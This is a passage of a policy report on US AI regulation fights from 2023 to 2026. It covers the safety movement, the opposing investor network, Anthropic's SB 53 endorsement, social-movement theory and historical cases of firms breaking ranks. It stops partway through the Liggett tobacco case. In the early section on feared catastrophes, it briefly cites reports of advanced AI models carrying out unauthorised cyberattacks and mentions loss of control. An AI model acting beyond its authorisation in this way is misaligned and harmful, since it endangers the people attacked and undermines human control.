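# Industry splits over AI regulation and the attacks on Anthropic

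## The safety movement, its opponents and the AI companies between them

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and the investors behind them, have disagreed publicly about whether the law should bind these companies. Much of the industry has resisted safety laws, especially those of US states. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, a California bill that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Trade associations, investors and David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, opposed the bill, and Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to influence regulators to its own advantage. The dispute has since spread to Congress and election campaigns.

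### What the safety movement asks of governments

The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, charities, donors, campaign groups and some employees of the AI companies. According to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), its members believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic and that the leading developers therefore need binding rules now.

The feared catastrophes include an engineered pandemic, a crippling cyberattack and an AI system that people can no longer control. *California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control was largely a theoretical worry in 2023, but it is less so now. The Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms*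 (2026) describes advanced models that have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

The demands vary widely in severity. The mildest is disclosure. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, requires companies to report safety incidents and publish information on their safeguards (Michigan Public, *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026). Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland goes further. He wants mandatory independent evaluation of the leading companies, and wants developers to be liable for the risks they create (Giella, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*, 2026). Others want rules on how companies confine their systems. One congressman has tried to write such rules into a House bill after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

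The strictest proposals are bans and pauses. An open letter of March 2023 called for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. In November 2026, Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wrote to the two candidates for Senate majority leader, urging them to consider banning "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems develop more capable AI systems without human direction (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026). Hickenlooper and Van Hollen are politicians, not movement organisers, and they combine these proposals with others on energy bills, jobs and competition. Still, demands that came from a small circle of specialists in 2023 are now being put to candidates for the Senate leadership.

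Many people want AI regulation without sharing the movement's central fear. Gage counts AI Safety as one of six factions in American AI politics. The people she calls AI Populists object mainly to who controls the technology, and many voters on the right have turned against data centres. These groups sometimes back the same candidates as the safety movement, but a vote against a data centre is weak evidence of a voter's view on model testing.

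### Frontier developers and preemption

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Computation is easier to measure than capability, so lawmakers usually count that instead. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins (2025), SB 53 applies to companies that train models with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single pieces of arithmetic, such as one multiplication). It places heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. It does not cover a start-up that builds an app on another company's model.

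In this report, a "safety-aligned developer" is a frontier developer that publicly supports binding safety rules for companies like itself. The term describes the company's policy position, not how safe its models are.

Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. The US Constitution makes federal law supreme, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) distinguishes two forms of preemption. Congress can write in a statute that it overrides state law, or courts can find that a federal law does so by implication.

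Preemption has become the main legal dispute because California and New York had passed general safety laws for frontier developers by early December 2026, but Congress had not. If Congress blocked the state laws without replacing them, developers would face no such rules. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) notes that Congress tried and failed to impose a moratorium on state AI laws in 2025. Republicans were circulating similar language again by November of that year, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025).

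President Trump then issued an executive order instructing his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold federal funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026) oppose the order in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* and regard it as a gift to industry lobbyists. An executive order cannot by itself override a state statute, so the question went back to Congress, where a Republican and a Democrat proposed a compromise in June 2026. Their federal framework would preempt state laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

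### Who opposes the movement

A countermovement is organised opposition that forms in response to a social movement and tries to block or reverse its gains. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* (2021), a study of 26 gun control and 29 gun rights groups in the United States, found significant asymmetries between the two sides. The sides also clearly differ in AI, where the countermovement is a loose alliance of investors, companies, trade associations and officials, with few ordinary members. "The opposition to AI regulation" refers to this alliance from here on.

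Venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, supply much of the opposition's money. The best known is Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenAI and many smaller AI companies. Its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, are the main funders of Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. Super PACs are political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with candidates. The Texas Tribune (2026) names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, as another backer.

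They argue that AI will bring abundance, and that regulation delays it, helps China and protects large incumbents from small challengers. They say fifty different sets of state rules would worsen these problems, so the country needs one national standard. A venture investor has a direct stake in the argument about challengers because it holds shares in dozens of small firms, and a fixed compliance cost is a greater burden for a small firm than for a large one.

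In 2024, the trade associations TechNet, Chamber of Progress and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier safety law. Companies also lobby on their own. OpenAI, Meta, Google's parent Alphabet and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to a count cited by Michigan Public from Issue One, a group that works to reduce the influence of money in politics. Anthropic spent $1.56 million on lobbying in the first quarter of 2026, more than OpenAI's $1.02 million.

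Several of the administration's AI officials came from venture capital. Sacks is a partner at Craft Ventures, which he co-founded in 2017. He became the White House's AI and cryptocurrency "czar" after Trump's election. Nandita Bose of Reuters reported that he left that post in March 2026 to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers. The council's members include Andreessen, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang, according to the Daily Signal. Sriram Krishnan, a former Andreessen Horowitz partner, shaped the administration's AI action plan. He was to leave at the end of June 2026 to found an outside institution for AI policy, according to *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026).

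Few of these people argue for no law at all. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Sacks prefers product liability, under which a company pays after its product has harmed someone, to an approval regime, under which it needs permission before it can sell. He leaves safety to the developers, and in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) he called the current fears "a panic". His contrast leaves out much of the dispute, since SB 53 is a disclosure law and doesn't require approval. Leading the Future denies that it opposes all state laws. Josh Vlasto, one of its leaders, told CNBC that the group supported the RAISE Act, though it had spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who had pushed for a stricter version than the one that became law.

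### The six companies

Six developers recur throughout the dispute. They sell different things, and the same rule would affect them differently.

| Company | What it sells | What it stands to gain or lose from rules |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The Claude models, mainly to businesses and programmers | It already publishes safety plans of the kind SB 53 requires, so such a law costs it little and binds its rivals; stricter rules could delay its own releases |
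| OpenAI | ChatGPT subscriptions, and access to its models for businesses | A very large consumer audience exposes it to lawsuits and to differing state laws; a single national standard would simplify its work |
| Google | Advertising and cloud computing, with its Gemini models built into search and office software | It can easily afford compliance, but rules could slow the spread of AI through its products; it also owns part of Anthropic |
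| Meta | Advertising on Facebook and Instagram | It has released many models for anyone to download, and would lose from a law that held developers responsible for what others do with them |
| Microsoft | Office software and cloud computing, including access to other companies' models | Clear rules could reassure its corporate customers; costs for OpenAI reach it too, because it owns a large stake in that company |
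| xAI | The Grok chatbot and models; Elon Musk founded it and has since merged it into his rocket company, SpaceX | It has lower AI sales than its largest rivals over which to spread the fixed costs of compliance |

OpenAI and Anthropic also compete directly for customers, staff and investment. Michigan Public reported in June 2026 that both were planning to sell shares to the public. Molly White, a researcher and critic of the industry, told the broadcaster that their political fight mirrors their commercial one.

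### Why a developer can stand on both sides

The people who fear advanced AI and the people who build it come in part from the same small community. Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes* traces it to the Extropians, a mid-1990s internet mailing list of technology enthusiasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became the safety movement's most insistent voice, wrote there as a teenager. Nick Bostrom, later the author of *Superintelligence*, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, also wrote there.

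The safety movement and the AI companies have kept their ties. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn, the investor who led its first large funding round, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute, the charity behind the 2023 pause letter. Musk signed that letter and announced xAI four months later. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

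Anthropic says it builds a technology it fears because powerful AI is coming whether or not it takes part, and it is better to have cautious developers at the frontier than to leave the field to others. On this view, a law would slow every company, while a company that slowed down alone would only give a rival the lead. Many in the safety movement reject the first step of this reasoning and argue that another well-funded competitor makes the race faster. A company may also profit from a rule it sincerely wants for the public's sake, so its support for the rule is not enough to establish its motive.

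People within a company do not always share its position. Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, according to Gage, while other OpenAI employees helped to fund Dream NYC, a group allied with the safety side. Anthropic's giving is less divided. The company has given $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that favours regulation. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers have given to the nonprofit's affiliated super PACs.

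### Chronology, 2023 to December 2026

- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute publishes its open letter calling for a six-month pause.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposes a federal licensing agency for powerful AI at a Senate hearing.
- 30 May 2023: Heads of the leading AI companies sign the statement on extinction risk.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order that requires developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government.
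- 29 September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump revokes Biden's order on his first day in office.
- 17 June 2025: A working group that Newsom convened after the veto publishes its final report, which California Assembly analysts describe as the basis of SB 53.
- 1 July 2025: The Senate votes 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.
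- August 2025: Leading the Future launches.
- 8 September 2025: Anthropic endorses SB 53.
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53.
- 14 October 2025: Sacks publicly accuses Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs the executive order against state AI laws.
- December 2025: New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signs the RAISE Act.
- February 2026: Anthropic announces its first $20 million for Public First Action.
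- 27 February 2026: Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a dispute over military uses.
- 26 March 2026: Sacks announces that he is leaving his post as AI czar.
- 4 June 2026: Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan propose a three-year preemption of state laws.
- August 2026: Representative Suhas Subramanyam seeks containment rules in the FRONTIER Act.
- 3 November 2026: Democrats win control of both houses of Congress.
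- 23 November 2026: Van Hollen publishes his AI plan.
- 30 November 2026: Sacks objects to a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations, which EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts at about a hundredth of the computation behind leading models.
- 3 January 2027 (scheduled): The new Congress convenes, and Democrats gain the power to subpoena AI companies; Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, track the inquiries they have promised.

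## Why theory expects a dissenting firm to weaken an opposition

When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it was only one of several AI developers, and the opponents of AI regulation included much richer companies. But several theories imply that a single dissenter can significantly weaken such an alliance. Other research suggests that business alliances depend less on unity than they appear to, or that threats strengthen them. None of this work concerns AI, and much of it concerns street protest. It is useful here mainly for identifying which events would be evidence that the split mattered.

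### When countermovements arise

The standard account is *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), by the sociologists David Meyer and Suzanne Staggenborg. They argue that a countermovement is likely to arise when a movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and political allies are available to that group.

All three conditions held in AI by 2025. President Biden's executive order and the passage of SB 1047 through California's legislature had shown that the safety movement could win, though neither the order nor the bill survived. Testing and liability rules threatened to raise developers' costs and slow their work, which would reduce their investors' returns. Opponents of regulation then gained allies in the Trump administration.

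The threatened interests are usually economic. In *Environmental Countermovements*, a study of the opposition to American climate policy, Brulle and Aronczyk (2019) quote the sociologist Richard Gale's remark that countermovements typically represent "economic interests directly challenged by the emergent social movement". But they also found a strong ideological strand of people who objected to government regulation in general, and they warn against treating such an opposition as a single group.

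This mixture affects what a dissenting company can achieve. If the company shows that the cost of a rule is bearable, a developer that opposed the rule because of its cost may change its mind, but an investor who thinks the government should not regulate software will not.

### Divided elites

In political opportunity theory, a movement's prospects depend heavily on circumstances outside it. Sidney Tarrow, one of its main theorists, defined political opportunities as features of the political environment that encourage people to act together "by affecting their expectations for success or failure". Meyer and Minkoff (2004) find this definition helpful and adopt it in *Conceptualizing Political Opportunity*.

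Doug McAdam listed four features of political opportunity: how open the political system is, how stable the alignments among elites are, whether challengers have allies in the elite, and how able and willing the state is to repress them. Tarrow also counted conflicts within and among elites as an element of opportunity, according to Kriesi's *The Political Opportunity Structure of New Social Movements*. A united elite can ignore a challenger or present its own view as the only informed one. When the elite divides, it loses that advantage, and one part of it may look for support among the challengers. McAdam's study of the civil rights movement and Tarrow's of Italian protest both found that such divisions increased mobilisation, according to Ramos's *Opportunity for Whom?* (2008).

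Tarrow's definition refers to expectations, so a disagreement has to be visible, as Anthropic's public endorsement was. A company that privately tells legislators it could accept a bill may affect a few votes, but it gives campaigners and other companies no reason to revise their estimate of the bill's chances.

The evidence for the theory is mixed. Meyer (2004), in *Protest and Political Opportunities*, tabulates eleven studies that tested it against rival explanations. Five supported it, four did not and two gave mixed results. Only two of the eleven measured changes in policy, the outcome that matters here. One found that sympathetic allies helped homeless people's groups in American cities gain influence. The other found that changing ideas about gender roles mattered more to the success of women's suffrage than formal political openings did.

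The sociologist Jeff Goodwin organised a broader test, in which a team coded a hundred books on different movements for McAdam's four features and found at least one feature in 59 of them. Meyer cautions that the coders often disagreed and that the sample included artistic movements, such as hip-hop, that made no demands on any government. Even so, 59 is low for a theory that once dominated its field.

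Goodwin and Jasper (1999) had earlier raised a more basic objection in *Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine*. They argue that the theory is true by definition if "opportunity" covers everything that helps people to act together, but cannot explain most actual movements if it covers only a short list of political factors. The same problem could easily arise in AI. Some disagreement among companies will precede almost any safety law, so an observer can almost always find one afterwards and credit it with the result. The best protection against this is to state in advance what the theory rules out.

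The theory also grew out of research on excluded groups, such as Black Americans under segregation, for whom a less repressive state made protest possible. The AI safety movement has wealthy donors, professional lobbyists and friends inside the companies, so two of McAdam's four features, openness and repression, matter much less to it. Meyer suggests that well-connected groups may have to lose their access before they protest.

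For that reason, Meyer and Minkoff separate openings for mobilisation from openings for policy change, which can move in opposite directions. Campaigners against nuclear weapons in the United States drew their widest support when government policy was most hostile to them and they had the least chance of changing it. If Anthropic's dissent helped the safety movement, the effect may show up in laws rather than in the movement's size.

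### How one firm's dissent could matter

The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in 1958 that a group needs both resources and unity to be powerful. In *Power without Efficacy*, a draft essay on American corporate leaders, Mizruchi (2007) calls this idea a staple of political thought but notes that the evidence for it is uneven. Studies of military units, for instance, have found no clear relation between cohesion and performance.

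Companies can also be united in their public positions, in the organisations they act through or in pooling their money. An opposition whose members disagree in public can still share organisations and money. A dissenting firm could affect all three kinds of unity, as well as the legislators the opposition is trying to persuade.

Legislators who vote to regulate a profitable local industry risk being accused of driving away jobs. If a leading company in that industry supports the bill, they can reply that a business that would have to obey the rule wants it. This political cover matters most to undecided legislators and adds little for those who have already made up their minds. It can also help a governor who vetoed an earlier bill and needs a reason to sign the next one.

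Dissent also weakens the argument that a rule is unworkable. Companies know far more than legislators about what a rule would cost to follow, so when every company says it cannot comply with a bill, a legislator cannot easily tell whether the warning is honest or self-interested. A dissenting company that already publishes the kind of safety plan the bill requires disproves the claim that no developer can comply.

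A company's endorsement of a rule does not disprove the claim that compliance would cost some other developer too much, since one company's costs are poor evidence of another's. A legislator should discount the endorsement if the rule would burden the company's rivals more than the company, and give it more weight if making it hurts the company.

Trade associations also depend on their members for dues and for engineers who explain technical points to legislative staff. An association that wants to keep a large member has reason to avoid positions that the member rejects, so it may soften its stance or say nothing.

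The financial effect depends on whether the company had been funding the opponents. Suppose, for illustration, that a bill's opponents have $100 million and its supporters have $20 million, a gap of $80 million. If a company that had been giving the opponents $10 million gives it to the supporters instead, the gap falls to $60 million. If the company had given nothing before, the same $10 million reduces the gap only to $70 million.

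Movements sometimes try to cause such losses. *A Neglected Mechanism of Social Movement Political Influence* (2014) describes campaigns that try to undermine the opposition to a reform by targeting the corporations that oppose it rather than the politicians who will vote on it. A company that changes sides voluntarily can have a similar effect without a campaign.

Finally, the first dissenter may make it easier for others to dissent. The first company to dissent takes all the criticism from investors, officials and other companies. A second company shares that criticism and can point out that its position is no longer eccentric.

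### An illustration with five firms

The sociologist Mark Granovetter set out the logic of this last step in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each member of a group has a threshold, the number or proportion of others who must act before that member will. At that point, the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks for that member.

The numbers below are invented to show how the model works and do not estimate any real company's position. Five firms, A to E, each decide whether to publicly support a safety law. A firm with a threshold of 0 will support it alone, while a firm with a threshold of 2 waits until two others have.

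| Situation | Thresholds of A, B, C, D and E | Average threshold | Firms that end up supporting the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced thresholds | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2.0 | 5 |
| B is slightly more cautious | 0, 2, 2, 3, 4 | 2.2 | 1 |
| Every firm is willing, but none will go first | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Opponents punish A, and the other firms grow more cautious than in the first row | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.8 | 1 |
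| B is slightly more cautious, but an accident makes B to E more willing | 0, 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1.4 | 5 |

With evenly spaced thresholds, A's support is enough to bring in B, their combined support is enough to bring in C, and so on until all five firms support the law. If B's threshold is 2 instead of 1, A is the only supporter, even though the firms are almost as willing on average as before. The firms in the third row are the most willing in the table on average, but none supports the law because none will go first.

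Punishment works by raising the thresholds of the firms that have not yet moved. In the fourth row, each of them needs one more ally than in the first, so A again ends up alone. Firm E can now never move, because its threshold is 5 and there are only four other firms.

The last row starts from the second and supposes that a serious AI accident lowers each remaining firm's threshold by one, so that all five support the law. This result needs both the accident and A's dissent. Without A, B and C would still be waiting for another firm to start, and A's dissent alone did not bring in all five. A historian who looked only at the order of events could give either one all the credit.

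The order of events can mislead in another way. B might have had a threshold of 0 all along and taken longer to decide than A, in which case A did not influence it.

The model is also crude. It counts every firm equally, though Google's support would probably reassure a hesitant company more than a small developer's would. It treats support as a yes or no, though a company can endorse a weak law to prevent a strong one. And it assumes that one firm's support always makes the next firm's more likely, though direct competitors may dislike being seen to follow each other.

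### Whether unity gives business its power

Some research casts doubt on the idea that unity makes an opposition strong. In *American Business and Political Power* (2000), the political scientist Mark Smith analysed American lawmaking since the Second World War and found that business loses legislative battles unless the public supports it. Companies unite mainly on issues such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability. These issues also receive the most media attention, so voters learn enough about them to hold their representatives to account.

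Smith concludes that representatives respond more to their constituents when companies are united. He argues that companies influence legislation most when they work with think tanks and similar organisations to shape what Americans believe the government should do.

If this is right, Anthropic's dissent broke a unity that had done little to help the opposition. Public attention could also explain both the dissent and any laws that followed, because when voters care about an issue, companies have a reason to take the popular side and legislators have a reason to act.

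But Smith's finding comes from comparing different issues, so it does not show that a divided industry would do just as well on the same bill. Companies tend to unite when a popular proposal threatens many of them at once, and they might lose such a fight however well they organised. United business has also won some large battles. Mizruchi recalls that it blocked a national consumer protection agency in 1978. In the same period its lobbying defeated a labour bill that the unions had thought almost certain to pass, even though Democrats held the presidency and both houses of Congress.

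Mizruchi himself argues that this unity has since disappeared. In the decades after the Second World War, he says, an active state, strong unions and the big commercial banks kept the leaders of large American companies fairly moderate and cooperative. The banks lent to every industry, so they cared about the economy as a whole. They could also discipline businessmen who stepped out of line, as they did James Ling and Saul Steinberg in the late 1960s.

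By the early 1980s business had greatly reduced the power of the state and the unions. The banks then lost influence as companies found other ways to borrow, and a wave of takeovers made chief executives worry about keeping their own jobs. With little left to win together, companies pursued their separate interests. They seldom fought one another openly. During the 1986 tax reform, for example, one firm after another lobbied Congress for amendments, which produced a long list of privileges for individual companies. Mizruchi later developed the argument in a 2013 book.

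The sociologist G. William Domhoff disputes Mizruchi's account of what the state, the unions and the banks did after the war, and argues that corporate leaders have remained united. *The Collective Organization of America's Business Leaders* (2023) reports that researchers have reached no consensus on whether corporate leaders have become less cohesive over the past thirty years.

Mizruchi's account implies that it is not unusual for an AI company to go its own way, and that there may have been little unity for Anthropic to break. It also implies that a fragmented industry will not necessarily face strict rules. *Elite fragmentation and the decline of the United States* (Mizruchi and Hyman, 2014) argues that corporate leaders have become collectively weak but increasingly able to win individual favours from the state. Divided AI companies might likewise get a safety law full of exceptions,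 each written for one of them.

This argument applies only partly here. Mizruchi mostly asks whether business can help solve national problems such as budget deficits, which takes long cooperation. Blocking a bill takes much less, and a few determined companies may be able to do it without the rest.

### When the others close ranks

Mizruchi thinks that success divided business. A new threat may therefore reunite it. Two of the five favourable results in Meyer's table fit this pattern. External threats encouraged student groups on American campuses to form coalitions, and threat was the key to the growth of armed "Patriot" militias. These groups are very different from trade associations, but the same logic applies to companies. A dissenter that makes a law more likely to pass also increases the threat to everyone who still opposes it, which gives them a reason to spend more.

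It also gives them a reason to punish the dissenter. Punishment can be worthwhile even if the dissenter never changes its mind, because it can deter the next company from dissenting, as in the fourth row of the table. The banks Mizruchi describes could discipline companies that needed credit. Investors, suppliers and officials have similar power over AI developers, which need capital, computing power and government customers.

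Punishment can also backfire. It draws attention to the disagreement, and a company that accepts losses for its position becomes harder to dismiss as self-interested.

An opposition with enough money may hardly need the dissenting firm. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* studied gun control and gun rights groups from 1945 to 2015, using news accounts, government records, opinion polls and data on the groups' capacity. Both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but the gun rights side, which had more stable revenue, sustained its growth for longer and depended far less on such moments.

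By analogy, venture capital could sustain the opposition to AI regulation for years, while the safety movement would grow after each alarming incident and shrink as news coverage faded. The analogy is loose, because the study measured the growth of groups and not the laws they won, and because the gun rights movement has millions of ordinary supporters, which the AI opposition lacks. The analogy also omits that a rich dissenter can fund the other side. Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action might keep safety campaigners working between incidents if the company keeps giving, which could matter more than anything it withheld from the opposition.

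### Whether Anthropic had a camp to leave

A firm breaks ranks when it publicly supports a rule that most of its industry opposes, as Anthropic did in September 2025. The word "defection" also implies that the company once belonged to the opposition, which is doubtful given its early ties to the safety movement. Someone who saw Anthropic as part of that movement from the start would not be surprised that it supported a safety law.

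But Anthropic sells the same kind of product as OpenAI and Google, needs the same chips and investors, lobbies as they do, and would face the same rules. The answer could again depend on which of the three forms of unity is considered. For example, a company might share none of the opposition's views and still pay dues to an association that lobbies for those views.

McAdam's list counts unstable alignments among elites separately from the presence of elite allies, which helps to distinguish two possibilities. If Anthropic belonged to the opposition, its endorsement of SB 53 divided that opposition. If it did not, the endorsement showed that the safety movement had a powerful ally. The industry as a whole was divided in either case.

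Some of the effects described above do not depend on the answer. A legislator can still cite the support of a company the law would bind, though opponents will reply that this company was always in favour. Either way, Anthropic's ability to comply is an equally good counterexample to the claim that no company can.

The other effects become much weaker. An opposition cannot lose money and expertise it never had, so Anthropic's contributions would change the balance as the outside company's did in the $10 million illustration. Other developers would also learn less from its example. A company with a threshold of 1 will keep waiting for a firm like itself to go first if it regards Anthropic as a special case.

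If a developer lobbied against a safety law and later supported a similar one, that would be a much clearer case of defection and better evidence that the opposition was breaking up.

### Five predictions

The first four predictions below follow from the idea that division weakens an opposition, and the fifth is the main alternative. They are not entirely incompatible, since the remaining opponents could unite, spend more and still lose. Nobody can observe what would have happened without Anthropic's dissent, so the evidence has to come from timing, the reasons legislators and companies gave, and comparison with earlier bills.

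1. Positions diverge and associations soften. Companies' public statements on safety laws should grow further apart, and trade associations should move from outright opposition towards requests for amendments, neutrality or silence. Associations that went on opposing each new bill as firmly as before would count against this.

2. Bills pass that would have failed. The best evidence would be a close vote, or an undecided legislator or governor who cited the company's support. A law that its sponsors had already weakened enough to satisfy most critics would be poor evidence, because it might have passed anyway.

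3. Other firms follow. More developers should publicly support binding rules for companies like themselves, including some that had opposed such rules. If a serious accident or a swing in public opinion came first, it might explain the change just as well. Support for a weak federal law whose main effect would be to override stricter state laws should not count.

4. The opposition's money and organisation shrink or split. Donors should withdraw, associations should lose members, or rival groups should form within the industry. Growing contributions from the same donors to the same committees would count against this, even if companies' public positions had moved apart.

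5. The rest close ranks and retaliate. The remaining opponents should coordinate more closely, spend more and impose costs on the dissenter, and other companies should keep quiet to avoid the same treatment. Higher spending would not be enough to confirm this, because an opposition that fears it is losing also spends more. The prediction does best if spending rises while safety laws stall and no other developer follows.

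## What followed when firms broke ranks in other industries

Companies broke ranks over climate policy, cigarettes and racial segregation decades ago, so the consequences are easier to trace than in AI. The oil company BP left the main American business coalition against climate policy in the late 1990s. Liggett, a small cigarette maker, settled with the states suing its industry, and Philip Morris, the largest, later asked for federal regulation. In the South, some white business owners stopped defending segregation in the early 1960s.

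Three cases are too few to establish what usually happens. These three are the ones people remember, and they probably overstate what dissent achieves, because a company whose dissent changed nothing would have left less of a record. Researchers also know much more about the cigarette makers' motives than about BP's, because lawsuits forced the cigarette makers to publish millions of pages of internal documents.

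### BP and the Global Climate Coalition

The National Association of Manufacturers set up the Global Climate Coalition in June 1989 to resist mandatory cuts in carbon emissions. *Advocating inaction* (Brulle, 2022) reconstructs the coalition's history from tax records, archives, congressional testimony and interviews. The coalition grew from 16 member organisations to 79 within two years. On average, electric utilities and the coal, steel and rail industries together made up 45% of the members, while oil and gas made up only 15%.

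In December 1995 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, concluded that human influence on the climate was discernible. That same month, the coalition's own scientists told it that nearly all the contrarian arguments were false. It kept disputing the science anyway and joined an attack on the integrity of Ben Santer, lead author of the panel's key chapter. The attack failed. BP resigned soon afterwards, in October 1996, according to Brulle. Other accounts put the resignation later, including Down To Earth's *A business group critical of the Kyoto Treaty loses yet another member*, which gives 1998.

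The public break came in May 1997, when BP's chief executive, John Browne, gave a speech at Stanford University. In *Positive action by industry needed on global climate change, BP says*, Browne (1997) argued that the time to consider policy was when society took the possibility of climate change seriously, rather than after conclusive proof. "He's out of the church," one industry figure told the Los Angeles Times in *Oil Executive Breaks With Industry*. In an interview for BSR's *Being Bold*, Browne recalled that the president of the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, had said much the same, and that most of the industry was against him.

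The coalition remained strong at first. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that exempted developing countries or would seriously harm the American economy. The coalition had helped the sponsors gather support. Its spending peaked that year at more than $2 million. In September it joined several trade associations in a separate $13 million publicity campaign against the treaty that governments were about to negotiate in Kyoto. That campaign cost more than the $8.3 million the coalition recorded spending in its whole existence.

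BP's resignation can't have hurt the coalition much financially. In 1994 a company paid at most $10,000 in dues and the coalition's income was just over $400,000, so losing one member would have cost it at most about 2.5% of its income.

Other large companies eventually followed. Shell, Dow Chemical and American Electric Power left before the end of 1999. According to Dunn's *Fossil fuel coalition is burning out*, Ford, DaimlerChrysler, Texaco, General Motors and the electric utility Southern Company left between early December 1999 and mid-March 2000. This left the coalition with no carmakers and only two oil producers. The Independent called Ford's exit a "devastating blow" to the motor and oil industries' resistance.

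But the coalition had largely won by then. President Clinton never sent the Kyoto Protocol to the Senate, which would have rejected it. One coalition official told Brulle that many American firms "turned their attention elsewhere" because they thought the Senate would never ratify the treaty. The coalition had already tried to raise money for another campaign in 1998, but its members were uninterested for the same reason. Shareholder resolutions and a campaign by the environmental group Ozone Action gave companies another reason to leave an organisation they no longer needed.

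Some firms left the Global Climate Coalition without changing their minds. The Global Climate Coalition (1999) said that its position and Ford's on the Kyoto Protocol "remain identical". It had an obvious interest in saying so, but Down To Earth reported that Texaco also denied any fundamental difference when it resigned. The coalition was breaking up, but its members' stated positions had changed much less.

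In March 2000 the Global Climate Coalition reorganised to admit only trade associations, which allowed a company to withdraw its name while its association stayed. President Bush pulled out of the Kyoto Protocol a year later. In June 2001, officials preparing to meet the coalition wrote talking points that credited it with influencing his decision. The coalition announced in January 2002 that it was disbanding.

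Other organisations continued the work. *Brown Climate and Development Lab brings new wave of climate change countermovement* (Roberts, 2019) summarises another study by Brulle, which covered twelve coalitions that opposed climate action between 1989 and 2015. More than 2,000 organisations belonged to at least one of them, and 179 belonged to two or more. The coalitions mobilised against Kyoto in 1997, against Senate climate bills in 2003 and 2004, and again in 2007 and 2008. Many disbanded after Republicans won the House in 2010 and the threat of legislation receded. When a coalition closes, that is therefore poor evidence that its backers have dropped their opposition.

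Drexel University's *Exposing the Networks of Climate Action Opposition, It’s Not Just Oil…* (2019) lists Southern Company among the influential members of the network opposing climate action, though the company had left the Global Climate Coalition in 2000. The list covers the whole period, so it does not show what the company did after leaving.

No federal limit on carbon emissions followed BP's departure. In 2007 Ford and Chrysler joined General Motors in a partnership that called for legal limits, according to NRDC's *Ford and Chrysler Join Call for Global Warming Cap* (2007). Two years later the House passed a bill to cap emissions. The American Petroleum Institute's public relations firm organised 20 rallies against the bill and presented them as the work of ordinary citizens, and the bill died in the Senate. *Big Oil and Climate Regulation* records that ExxonMobil and ConocoPhillips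 did not join BP and Shell in backing a carbon tax until 2017, twenty years after Browne's speech. Congress did not enact the tax.

BP's example may have achieved so little partly because oil companies were a minor part of the opposition. *Supply chain linkages and the extended carbon coalition* found that most corporate opposition to climate action in the United States came from outside the highest-emitting industries, from companies that bought from heavy emitters or sold to them.

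### Liggett's settlements

Liggett had less than 2% of the American cigarette market in the mid-1990s, when states began suing the industry for the cost of treating sick smokers under Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for low-income people. Bennett LeBow, who ran Liggett's parent company, thought a single victory for the states would bankrupt it. In March 1996 he settled with five states. According to PBS, he agreed to pay $5 million over ten years and up to 7.5% of Liggett's pretax profit for as long as 25 years.

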